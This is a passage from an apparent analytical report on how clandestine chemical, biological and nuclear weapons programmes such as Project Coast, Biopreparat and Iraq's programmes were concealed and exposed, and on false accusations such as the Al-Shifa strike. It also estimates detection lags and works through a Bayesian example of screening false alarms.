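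American law enforcement had come across part of the purchasing network several years earlier. In 1990 it arrested Jerry Brandt, whose company bought supplies for Delta G, for trying to export microchip-making equipment to Hungary. Brandt pleaded guilty and was free to go home until his sentencing a year later. Basson paid for Brandt's return flight and went with him to the prosecutor's office and court. The charges concerned export controls, so prosecutors had no obvious reason to look for a biological weapons programme.

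### The arrest, the trunks and the hearings

In 1995 Nelson Mandela's new government took Basson back into the military medical service, partly to monitor him. Project Coast officially closed that year. In January 1997 the police narcotics division arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy. Shortly afterwards, investigators found trunks full of Project Coast documents at an associate's home. The National Intelligence Agency seized the documents and gave prosecutors and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission access to them.

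The Commission held public hearings on the programme in June and July 1998. It could grant amnesty to people who confessed to political crimes, which gave insiders a reason to talk. Jan Lourens, an engineer who had built equipment for Roodeplaat and made assassination weapons, applied for amnesty. Knobel, several scientists and the companies' former managers testified. Basson also testified but refused to apply for amnesty.

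The change of government made these hearings possible but did not by itself expose the programme. Knobel stayed on as surgeon-general until November 1997, more than three years after the election. Without the drugs arrest, the documents might have stayed in the trunks for much longer.

The records are still incomplete. Goosen found only three final reports among the files on antidotes and treatment, and he reckoned there should have been 76.

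The detection lag was 16 years, counting from 1981 to the discovery of the trunks in 1997. The first suspicion is harder to date, but South African fraud investigators were asking questions by 1992, and the American and British governments knew enough to protest in 1994. The lag would be shorter if either government had independent proof by then.

### The acquittal and the disciplinary case

Basson's trial opened in Pretoria in October 1999. Judge Willie Hartzenberg dropped the charges of conspiring to murder people abroad, ruling that the court had no jurisdiction over murders committed outside the country. In April 2002 he acquitted Basson of all the other charges. The Constitutional Court held in 2005 that Hartzenberg had been wrong to drop the conspiracy charges, but prosecutors did not bring them again.

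The secrecy inside the programme made the case harder to prove. Goosen testified that he and his colleagues had agreed early on that they did not want details about targets. Few witnesses could therefore trace a poison from the laboratory to a victim. Some who claimed they could were killers themselves, and Hartzenberg thought they had implicated Basson to avoid prosecution.

The financial evidence also failed. Bruwer concluded that Basson secretly owned WPW, a group of companies registered in the Cayman Islands that held shares in many of the programme's suppliers. Basson said it belonged to foreign partners. Hartzenberg found that WPW had served the army throughout, and that Bruwer had followed a misleading paper trail laid to hide Project Coast's dealings. Prosecutors can therefore find it very hard to use a front company's accounts against the people who ran it, because a false entry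 may be evidence of theft or just part of the cover.

The prosecution thought the judge, Hartzenberg, had made up his mind early. Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026) recounts that the lead prosecutor, Anton Ackermann, accused him of bias and asked him to step down, but Hartzenberg refused.

Basson later practised as a cardiologist in Cape Town. The Health Professions Council, which licenses South African doctors, has been trying to discipline him since it received complaints in about 2000. By 2025 it had spent more than 20 million rand, according to Medical Brief's *After 25 years and R20m, ‘Dr Death’ seeks permanent stay order*. In December 2013 a panel found him guilty of unprofessional conduct and rejected his argument that he had acted as a soldier. But Medical Brief reported that the High Court later ruled that two of the three panel members should have stepped aside because they belonged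 to medical associations that had called for his removal from the register. The Council's last appeal against that ruling failed in February 2020.

Basson then asked the High Court to stop the case permanently, arguing that the events lay 40 to 45 years in the past and involved none of his patients, as Venter reports in *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson’s request to halt disciplinary proceedings*. Around the start of April 2026, Judge Irene de Vos refused because the charges were serious and Basson had not shown enough evidence of harm from the delay. The four charges cover large-scale production of drugs and tear gas, loading of CR into mortar bombs, substances for tranquillising kidnapped prisoners, and cyanide capsules for soldiers to use for suicide. The court later refused him leave to appeal, according to *Apartheid-Era Doctor Loses Bid to Halt Disciplinary Case* by Al-Ahed News,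 a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah. If the Council finds against Basson, he will lose the right to practise.

### Commercial cover or weak oversight

The companies' commercial form did fool some people, and it even helped to hide information from parts of the South African state. The army wanted to buy Delta G's tear gas through Armscor, but Armscor was not supposed to know who made it. According to Basson, the programme used another company, Intramex, to buy the gas from Delta G and sell it on. Charles van Remoortere, a Belgian businessman, supplied protective suits after the surgeon-general assured him that the project was purely defensive. He let Basson use his bank account in Luxembourg, and a financial consultant there moved money through it on Basson's instructions.

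The cover was much less effective on other scientists. Gould and Folb describe the real work of both companies as an open secret in the small Afrikaans-speaking scientific community, where people jokingly called Delta G "the secretive organisation". The scientists who knew kept quiet for other reasons. Some thought the government's enemies were legitimate targets, and all had signed secrecy agreements. One said he feared for his life because Basson had warned him about the consequences of leaving or speaking out.

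Weak oversight probably did more than the commercial cover to keep the programme going. Botha chose the companies' auditor, who did not physically check what the companies had bought. Project Coast also avoided the armed forces' normal accounting and security checks. In March 1990 the army closed a separate programme for buying protective equipment because the threat of chemical attack had faded. But Project Coast apparently did not have to justify its budget again, and it received 65.8 million rand for the year from April 1991.

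Political isolation helped hide the programme to a more limited extent. Sanctions gave many South African importers a reason to hide who they were, so a secretive buyer did not necessarily look like a weapons maker. But the programme's staff travelled, bought equipment abroad and worked with foreign scientists, which gave other governments chances to notice it.

In the mid-1980s, a competent auditor with full access could probably have found that Roodeplaat depended almost entirely on the army for money. To learn what the army was paying for, the auditor would have needed the project files or a scientist willing to talk.

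## False accusations: Al-Shifa in 1998 and Iraq in 2003

Because a weapons plant can be disguised as an ordinary factory, governments can mistake an ordinary factory for a weapons plant. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, American aircraft bombed a factory at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, that Iraq said made milk powder for babies. General Colin Powell, the most senior officer in the US armed forces, said it was a biological weapons plant, and officials cited its military guards as evidence. Iraq brought foreign journalists to the ruins, where a sign that looked staged read "Baby Milk Plant" in English and Arabic. However, a French company had built the factory, and dairy technicians from New Zealand had seen it packing milk powder the year before.

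The United States did not withdraw its charge against the milk factory, and a White House paper repeated it in January 2003. Later evidence gives it little support. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Iraq took over two civilian sites for its biological weapons programme in 1990, one of them a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant. Its account of the programme's research sites does not include the milk factory. Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, was not damaged in the 1991 war because American planners did not know what it was.

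### The strike on Al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. The United States responded on 20 August with cruise missiles. Most were aimed at training camps in Afghanistan, but some destroyed Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The factory strike killed one person and injured eleven, according to Human Rights Watch's *The United States*.

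The American government's only physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. The CIA concluded that only VX production could explain the amount.

The rest of the case relied on inference. Bin Laden had given money to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, and American officials believed that Al-Shifa belonged to it. An intelligence official told reporters that soldiers patrolled the site and that his colleagues had seen none of its products on sale.

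The 9/11 Commission later found that some officials had doubts before the strike. Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes on the National Security Council staff, at first warned Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility". She also called the link to bin Laden uncertain. Senior State Department officials thought they had separate confirmation of the nerve gas story, but the Commission found that they and the White House staff had probably relied on the same report.

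The CIA had withdrawn more than 100 earlier reports about terrorist threats in Sudan because it judged them fabrications, according to *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings* (Whitfield, 1998), a speech to Congress that drew on newspaper reporting.

Berger told the Commission that he had considered what would happen if the United States spared the factory and terrorists released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. His argument applies even if the factory was unlikely to be guilty, as long as the potential harm was large enough. It is a serious argument for doing something about a suspect plant, but a much weaker one for destroying it before anyone has inspected it.

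### How the case fell apart

Reporters reached the ruins within hours. CBS News' *Sudan Plant* described thousands of medicine bottles and pill packets there. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, former National Security Council staff members, defended the strike in The New York Review of Books in 2001, but acknowledged that the CIA had known the factory made medicines while Berger and the cabinet had not.

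Al-Shifa did not belong to the Military Industrial Corporation either. Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman, had bought it earlier that year, and American officials learned his name only after the strike. They then told reporters anonymously that he was a front man for bin Laden, and the government froze his bank accounts. Marshall (1999) pointed out in *US evidence of terror links to blitzed medicine factory was `totally wrong'* that this allegation could not have influenced the decision to attack.

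Idris's lawyers hired the investigation firm Kroll, which reported after four months that the factory had no military guards and no equipment for making chemicals. It found no contact between Idris and bin Laden, though a previous part-owner had once done business with bin Laden. Kroll was working for an interested party, but it made specific claims that the government could have contradicted.

When the US government had to answer Idris's lawsuit in May 1999, it released his money instead. *US admits Sudan bombing mistake* (Marshal, 1999) treated this as an admission of error. But according to Democracy Now!, the Treasury gave no explanation or apology and did not announce that it had changed its mind about Idris.

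### What remains disputed about the soil

Idris also commissioned tests of samples from the ruins. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance EMPTA breaks down into. The absence of EMPTA months after the strike proved very little, because when one laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, it recovered less than 2 per cent after five days. The absence of EMPA was stronger evidence, because EMPA probably lasts for years. British scientists had found a very similar residue in an Iraqi Kurdish village four years after a chemical attack there.

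Benjamin objected in a later exchange in The New York Review of Books that the factory's owner had paid for the tests while suing the United States. Firefighters' water and seasonal rain had washed the site before anyone took samples. Thomas Tullius, the American chemist who discussed the results with reporters, had not been to Sudan or published his findings. These are fair criticisms, but Marshall reports that samples from a septic tank that survived the attack were also clean, and rain is a less convincing explanation for those results.

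The CIA's own result is also hard to assess. Its sample was reportedly a month old when the laboratory analysed it, and most EMPTA in ordinary soil would have disappeared by then. The soil may have held a lot of EMPTA at first, or cold storage may have preserved it. Outsiders cannot tell because, as Human Rights Watch noted, the United States refused to let an independent laboratory examine the sample.

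Experts also disagreed about what the presence of EMPTA would prove. According to Democracy Now!'s *Empta*, the CIA said the chemical had no commercial use anywhere, while a spokesperson for the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention said it had legitimate commercial uses. Even if the CIA was right, the sample showed only that EMPTA had been near the factory months before the attack. Human Rights Watch (1998) argued that a target is lawful only if it is serving a military purpose when it is attacked.

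The Americans may have bombed the wrong building. United Nations inspectors suspected that Iraq had moved some chemical weapons work to Sudan, but they were interested in a smaller, more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). Jamal al-Fadl, a former member of al-Qaeda, testified in 2001 that he had visited a building in the Hilat Koko district in about 1993, where associates told him people were trying to make chemical weapons. Benjamin and Simon conclude that both Al-Shifa and the Hilat Koko building were probably involved. That goes beyond al-Fadl's testimony, which was hearsay about Hilat Koko several years before the bombing.

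John Gannon, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, also stood by the reporting on Sudan, telling The Weekly Standard in *An Evolving Assessment* that intelligence had pointed to three chemical weapons sites there. President Clinton, Berger and other senior officials still defended the strike to the 9/11 Commission, citing the soil evidence. The Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA. Al-Shifa was therefore very probably only a medicine factory, though nobody can now prove that EMPTA was never stored or spilled there.

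An international inspection in August 1998 might have come closer to an answer. Sudan asked the Security Council to investigate the ruins, but the United States kept the matter off the agenda. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so no state could have requested a challenge inspection before the strike.

American courts never examined the facts either. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the owners' suit in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010) because the wisdom of a military strike was a political question. For that ruling, the court assumed the owners' allegations were true, including the claim that Al-Shifa had produced over half the medicines used in Sudan, and that figure remains untested. If it is even roughly right, the harm from the strike went far beyond the casualties at the factory.

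The strike also set back American efforts to isolate the Sudanese government, according to Human Rights Watch. The 9/11 Commission thought the weak evidence, the failure to kill bin Laden and partisan attacks on Clinton probably affected later decisions about using force against al-Qaeda, although Berger said he had felt no constraint. In 2020 Sudan agreed to pay $335 million to victims of the embassy bombings. Daily Maverick's *The US and Sudan* argued that the United States should compensate Sudan in turn.

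In January 2025 the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war, and again published no evidence, as the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* points out. This charge is about use in battle and may well be true, but sceptics have reason to ask for more evidence because the United States bombed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in 1998 on secret evidence.

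### The claims about Iraq in 2002

On 24 September 2002, the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraqi forces could have some chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. In 2004 an official inquiry led by Lord Butler criticised the government for leaving out warnings about the limits of the intelligence. It also found that the dossier should have explained which weapons the 45-minute claim referred to. Intelligence officials had understood it to mean battlefield munitions, not long-range missiles.

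In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had probably stocked 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. Most of them thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme.

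Both governments said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Their main source was Rafid al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built production units that could move by road or rail to evade inspectors. The Germans passed on his claims, but CIA officers could not question him until 2004. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the American judgement about biological weapons had rested almost entirely on him.

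On 5 February 2003 Powell, by then secretary of state, showed the Security Council drawings of the mobile units and cited four human sources, including al-Janabi. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled one of the other three a fabricator in May 2002, but analysts kept using his report. In 2011 al-Janabi admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made up his story.

Al-Janabi's account was persuasive partly because much of it was true. He said the mobile units operated under cover of a project to clean seed for farmers, and the Iraq Survey Group confirmed that Iraq had built ten seed-cleaning plants. Some of the engineers on that project had also designed equipment for Al Hakam, and al-Janabi had access to both projects. An analyst could have confirmed many of his names and places without learning whether the laboratories existed.

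### What the inspectors found

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after four years away. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA handled the nuclear inspections. In less than four months, Blix's teams visited more than 400 sites.

On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had looked for the mobile units and found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no banned work. The IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. It also found that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

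The inspectors did find a clear violation. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown farther in tests than the permitted 150 kilometres. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and it had destroyed about 70 by the time the inspectors left on 18 March, two days before the invasion began.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group investigated al-Janabi's story. It identified nearly 90 people who might know about the mobile units and questioned more than 60, none of whom gave evidence that the units existed. Its staff went six times to Djerf al-Nadaf, a seed plant near Baghdad where al-Janabi had said lorries drove in through doors at the ends of a building. The end walls were continuous sheet metal with no sign of doors, and block walls two metres high stood in the way. The doorways at Al Ahrar, another seed plant, were too low for the lorries he had described.

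American forces had meanwhile captured two trailers in northern Iraq. In May 2003 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly described them as mobile biological weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen, which its army used to fill weather balloons. Analysts had been looking for mobile fermenters, and the trailers' tanks and pipes fitted that expectation.

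The Iraq Survey Group concluded in its final report of 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It also found no sign of research on biological agents for weapons after 1991. American troops found thousands of chemical shells and bombs over the following years, but these dated from before 1991 and many were corroded.

Some suspicions remained, because Iraq had kept equipment and skills that it could have used for biological weapons, and its intelligence service had run secret laboratories in Baghdad. The Survey Group reported only that it was "unable to confirm" the existence of even the mobile units. Some of its witnesses were evasive, and looters had destroyed one of the sites. Searching a country cannot rule out every small laboratory, even if it makes a weapons programme seem increasingly unlikely.

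### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

Iraq had hidden its biological programme from inspectors until 1995. It had also destroyed many weapons in 1991 without telling inspectors or keeping adequate records. As a result, it could not prove its account of its weapons in 2003, even though that account was largely true.

Inspectors could not work out how many weapons Iraq still held because they lacked reliable records of how many it had used or destroyed. For example, an Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Those bombs would have held roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might still have had them, or its wartime records might have been wrong. Blix warned the Security Council not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but many politicians treated the gap in the records as an estimate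 of Iraq's stockpile.

Iraq's own behaviour often made it look more suspicious. According to an employee of Baghdad's Central Public Health Laboratory, the intelligence service had run a secret laboratory there for several years. In December 2002, weeks after the inspectors returned, somebody removed all its equipment and documents. An outside observer would reasonably have seen this as hiding evidence, but it does not show what the evidence was. According to the Survey Group, Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have chemical or biological weapons.

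American and British officials knew that Iraq had fooled inspectors before, so when the new inspections found nothing, they tended to conclude that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. This was reasonable up to a point, because a fruitless search means little if the searchers had no real chance of finding anything, as at Tuwaitha in the 1980s, where the IAEA could enter only a few buildings. By 2003, however, inspectors had spent years in Iraq, could go anywhere, and had leads from foreign intelligence services. A large programme would have been much harder to hide, so finding nothing should have counted for more. The story of the mobile laboratories made officials less likely to give it that weight, because it offered a reason why inspectors would never find them.

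### How rare violations produce false alarms

A screening test can be quite accurate and still flag mostly civilian plants if very few plants are secretly making weapons. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows why. The numbers that follow are illustrative and are not estimates for any real country.

Suppose a country has 1,000 dual-use plants and two of them secretly make weapons. A test based on satellite pictures, purchases and soil samples flags 90 per cent of the plants that make weapons and 5 per cent of those that don't.

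| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plants | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Innocent plants | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| All plants | 51.7 | 948.3 | 1,000 |

The test flags about 52 plants, of which on average 1.8 are guilty. The probability that a flagged plant is guilty is therefore:

(0.002 × 0.90) ÷ (0.002 × 0.90 + 0.998 × 0.05) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 per cent.

A flagged plant is about 17 times as likely to be guilty as it was before the flag, so flags are useful for deciding where to send inspectors. But a government that bombed every flagged plant would hit about 28 innocent ones for each guilty one.

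If a plant also failed a second, equally accurate test, the probability that it was making weapons would rise to about 39 per cent, provided the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests rely on the same informant or the same soil sample, the second adds almost nothing. The State Department's supposed confirmation of the Al-Shifa report was probably worthless for this reason.

American analysts had separate reports that bin Laden wanted chemical weapons and had close ties to the Sudanese government, so the starting probability for Al-Shifa was higher than the two in a thousand for a factory picked at random. How much higher depends on how many other sites in Khartoum would have fitted the same reports, and UN inspectors already had a different one in mind.

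Analysts who expected to find weapons in Iraq in 2002 made a different kind of error. They gave too much weight to one informant whom they could not question, and too little to several hundred inspections that found no stockpile. Iraq's record justified a high starting probability, so they had not overlooked how rare such programmes are.

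## How long the programmes stayed hidden and what exposed them

The five programmes ran for an average of about 12 years before outsiders could prove what they were. The shortest detection lag was four or five years, for the German army's work in Soviet Russia, and the longest was 19, for Biopreparat. Staff numbers do not explain the difference. Biopreparat and Iraq's nuclear programme each employed nearly 30,000 people, but Biopreparat's lag was ten years longer. Project Coast was far smaller than either, and its lag fell between theirs.

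| | Germany's work in Soviet Russia | Biopreparat | Iraq, biological | Iraq, nuclear | Project Coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1921–22 | 1973 | 1983 | 1982 | 1981 |
| First suspicion | 1926 or earlier | 1975 | Late 1980s | Late 1980s | 1992 or earlier |
| Confirmation | 1926 | 1992 | 1995 | 1991 | 1997 |
| Detection lag | 4–5 years | 19 years | 12 years | 9 years | 16 years |
| Staff | No reliable total | About 30,000 | About 500 | About 27,000 | 165 at Delta G in 1987 |
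| Cover | Commercial aircraft manufacture | Medicines and vaccines | Farm research, animal feed and pesticide | An inspected research centre and ordinary factories | Front companies |
| What exposed it | An aggrieved contractor, the press and parliament | Defectors, then a new government | Purchase records and inspections | War, defectors and inspections | A drugs arrest under a new government |
| What ended it | Closure of the sites in 1933 | Yeltsin's decree of 1992 | War in 1991; demolition of the main plant in 1996 | Air raids in 1991 | Official closure in 1995 |

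Other start dates are defensible, and some change the lag a great deal:

- **Germany:** The army's dealings with the Soviets began in 1921, and it signed the Junkers contract in 1922. Its illegal arms production at home has almost no lag, because inspectors caught Krupp making guns in 1920.
- **Biopreparat:** The table uses the 1973 decree that created the organisation. Counting from the 1971 decree on the modern weapons programme gives 21 years. Counting from March 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force, gives 17. The first Soviet decree on biological weapons, in 1928, would give 64.
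- **Iraq, biological:** Iraq restarted its programme in 1983 after an earlier effort had faltered, according to Smithson. Counting from that effort, in the 1970s, gives about 20 years. Iraq did not ratify the Convention until 1991, so the lag from that date is only four.
- **Iraq, nuclear:** Scientists began exploring enrichment methods in 1982. If the decision to enrich in secret dates from 1981, the lag is ten years.
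- **Project Coast:** The army set up the project in 1981 and its first front company in 1982, which would make the lag 15 years.

The average lag is about 14 years using the earliest of these dates in each case (excluding 1928), and about 10 years using the latest (excluding the Krupp guns).

### Three more cases

From the early 1970s, chemists at a state institute in Moscow developed a family of nerve agents now called Novichok. Vil Mirzayanov headed the department that checked whether foreign spies could detect traces of the institute's work. In October 1991 he described the programme in a Moscow newspaper, but few people noticed. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a second article, and the following month Russia arrested Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets. As in the German trial of Kreiser and Ossietzky, the charge helped confirm the story. Prosecutors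 dropped the case in 1994.

Mirzayanov revealed the Soviet Novichok programme after about 20 years, but physical evidence emerged only after more than 45 years, when attackers used a Novichok agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The Soviet Union kept the programme secret but was not cheating on a global treaty, because none banned the production of chemical weapons when it developed these agents.

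Iran's undeclared nuclear work became public in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) credits an Iranian opposition group with exposing it, but Baker cites analysts who think American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. Inspectors confirmed in 2003 that Iran was building an enrichment plant. Iran told them that it had begun its centrifuge work in 1985, 18 years before that confirmation.

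Parts of Iran's programme took much longer to establish. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all three, which Iran struggled to explain. Baker counts this as a success for the Additional Protocol, though he noted in 2023 that nobody yet knew how long the detection had taken. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had used undeclared nuclear material in some of the work. Inspectors took the samples more than 15 years after that programme ended, and the agency needed about five more years to reach its conclusion. In June 2025 its board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, but Iran rejected the findings.

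Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. From 2014 OPCW inspectors found gaps in its declaration. In 2017 a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin in April that year, so it must have kept some or made more after its declaration. The OPCW's members later suspended some of Syria's rights, but inspectors could not search freely until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical programme, several times as many as Assad had declared.

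Syria's declaration worked partly as cover. The government gave up a large stockpile under international supervision, which made it easier to believe that nothing important remained.

### What broke the secrecy

People with inside knowledge helped to expose all five programmes, but their word alone was rarely enough. According to Smithson, an American military scientist dismissed Alibek's account of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy". Alibek's debriefers could not see why an army would want to improve agents that were already deadly. American intelligence did not question Sergei Popov, another senior Biopreparat scientist, until eight years after he reached the United States, and even then hardly asked about his past work. Some distrust of defectors is sensible, as al-Janabi's invented mobile laboratories showed. But in these cases officials had access to the witnesses and could have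 compared their accounts.

Accidents gave outsiders a reason to investigate. The Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths drew American attention within a year, but Meselson's team published its proof of the cause only after Yeltsin had admitted it. Basson's chance arrest revealed much more because it led to his programme's documents.

Purchase records mattered most in exposing Iraq's biological programme. In 1988 Iraq bought about 40 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for microbes, from the British company Oxoid. The Ministry of Health was the official customer, but the weapons scientists received the shipment. Hospitals use growth medium only in small amounts, to test samples from patients. United Nations inspectors obtained suppliers' records and compared Iraq's imports with its known uses, and by the spring of 1995 they had found that about 17 tonnes were unaccounted for. Iraq admitted in July that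 it had produced biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August.

This material balance worked because Iraq had imported the medium under its real name and in larger quantities than any hospital system needed. Unlike the IAEA at Tuwaitha, the biological inspectors had a record from the sellers, rather than from Iraq, of what had entered the country.

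Inspectors also had reason to doubt the cover story for Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological plant. In April 1991, after the war, Saddam Hussein approved converting it to make pesticide and animal feed. The site then made about 40 tonnes of pesticide a year, but farmers disliked the product because they had to sprinkle it on each plant by hand. Some inspectors recognised from their first visit to Iraq that officials were lying about the biological programme, but getting an admission took four years.

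Ordinary inspections have a poor record of finding hidden sites without help. Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used exceptional powers that the Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. The agency's normal procedures helped in North Korea, where its early measurements revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

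Wars and changes of government often provided the access that inspectors lacked, as in Iraq, Russia and South Africa. Baker adds that new leaders or changed circumstances helped reveal nuclear projects in Yugoslavia, Brazil and Libya. Among the five, only Germany's secret came out while the same political system remained in place. Germany also had the shortest lag, but one case is weak evidence that open politics brings faster exposure.

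### From suspicion to proof

Biopreparat came under public suspicion within two years of its start and was confirmed 17 years later. No outsider is known to have recorded a specific suspicion of Project Coast for about 11 years, but confirmation took only about five more. More intelligence gathering might therefore have helped in South Africa. In the Soviet case, outsiders already suspected the programme and mainly lacked evidence that could settle the argument.

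Suspicion mostly came from evidence that also had an innocent explanation, such as satellite photographs, and proof from admissions, documents, samples or several insiders whose accounts matched. Smithson quotes Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, as saying that American estimates of the Soviet programme in the 1980s "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they too often went beyond the evidence. The estimates were right that a programme existed, but doubting them was not unreasonable.

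The 1991 air war was a rough test of how well suspicion alone could identify weapons sites. American analysts searched for biological weapons sites by looking for fences, guard towers, air defences and large ventilation systems. They were broadly right about Salman Pak and Al Taji, but wrong about Al Kindi, Al Latifiyah and the milk factory at Abu Ghraib. They missed Al Hakam, which was heavily guarded, and Al Daura, a vaccine plant that the programme had taken over and did not guard heavily. Coalition aircraft also bombed 19 storage bunkers, but Iraq had hidden its filled biological weapons elsewhere.

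Analysts could also miss a site because it didn't look like their own country's. Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, was the Soviet programme's open-air testing ground. German wartime files had pointed to it as a biological test site, and aerial photographs taken in 1957 fitted that description. But in a 1965 report, American analysts declined to classify it as one, partly because its test grids were small and didn't resemble those at American proving grounds. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency still called it only a "candidate".

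According to SIPRI (2020), most government and independent analysts assumed in the 1980s that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme, separate from Project Coast. No one could prove it at the time, and the suspicion did not stop South Africa from building bombs. The first official sign of the programme was the weapon-grade uranium that the country declared after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk admitted the programme in March 1993, after South Africa had secretly dismantled its bombs.

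### What studies of nuclear programmes found

Researchers have studied the detection of nuclear programmes much more systematically than that of biological ones. Baker uses a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after promising under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. The IAEA's basic inspection system did not detect secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia or foreign purchases by South Korea. States that cheated generally did so outside inspected facilities, and Baker found none that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from an inspected one.

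The Additional Protocol widened the search, but assessments under it are slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still assessing 60 of the 132 states with the Protocol in force for undeclared nuclear material or activities. Most of those 60 were probably complying, so an unfinished assessment is normal and cannot serve as a warning.

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, studied how states seek nuclear weapons. He calls those that try to finish a bomb before anyone can intervene "hiders", and told MIT News that South Africa was "really the only hider that got out of the barn". He attributes South Africa's success partly to its remote location and partly to its skill in disguising what its enrichment plant could do. This is compatible with SIPRI's account, since analysts can believe a programme exists without knowing how far it has got. Narang's result is more encouraging than the detection lags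 because it concerns whether a state obtained the bomb. Iraq, for example, hid its programme for nine years and still failed. A biological programme may need much less time to produce something usable, so late exposure is less likely to prevent it.

The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* reports the accuracy of 199 judgements about nuclear intentions in American intelligence estimates from 1957 to 1966. In 1957 and 1958 analysts made 32 predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons, and only 44 per cent were correct. From 1960 to 1966 they made 51 such predictions, and 84 per cent were correct. When they completely ruled out a nuclear programme in those later years, they were wrong in about 3 of 35 cases.

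Spy satellites came into use just before the estimates improved, but they probably don't explain the improvement, because they mostly photographed countries other than those where it occurred. The results may also overstate the analysts' accuracy, because 58 of the 199 judgements concerned West Germany, Japan and India, and the first two were American allies with a free press. Only three concerned South Africa, and one of those was correct.

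*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It finds that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate the danger, except when they expected an arms race. More information about a government's intentions did not necessarily make their assessments more accurate. In 1969, for example, British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but said India could hide preparations for a simple demonstration. In December 1973 it reported that India might develop nuclear explosives "for peaceful purposes". The following May, India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, and British intelligence had not given ministers six months' warning.

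Good Authority describes a comparison of several countries' intelligence, including East Germany's, that ranks American intelligence first and British second. But *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, concludes that the United States overestimated the progress of some nuclear programmes and underestimated that of others.

None of these studies measures how long a hidden programme takes to detect. Baker gives one example for a ban based on performance, in which the United States accused Russia of breaking a treaty on missile ranges about five years after Russia began developing the missile. The violation may have been impossible to identify before the later flight tests, because a missile still being designed has no measured range. Five years is shorter than four of the five lags in the table, but it measures only the time to an accusation, which Russia denied.

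### A yearly chance of exposure

The simplest way to turn a detection lag into a probability is to assume that a programme faces the same chance of exposure, *p*, every year. The probability that exposure comes in year *n* is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *p*, and the average lag is 1/*p* years. An average of 15 years would imply:

*p* = 1/15 ≈ 0.067, or about 7 per cent a year.

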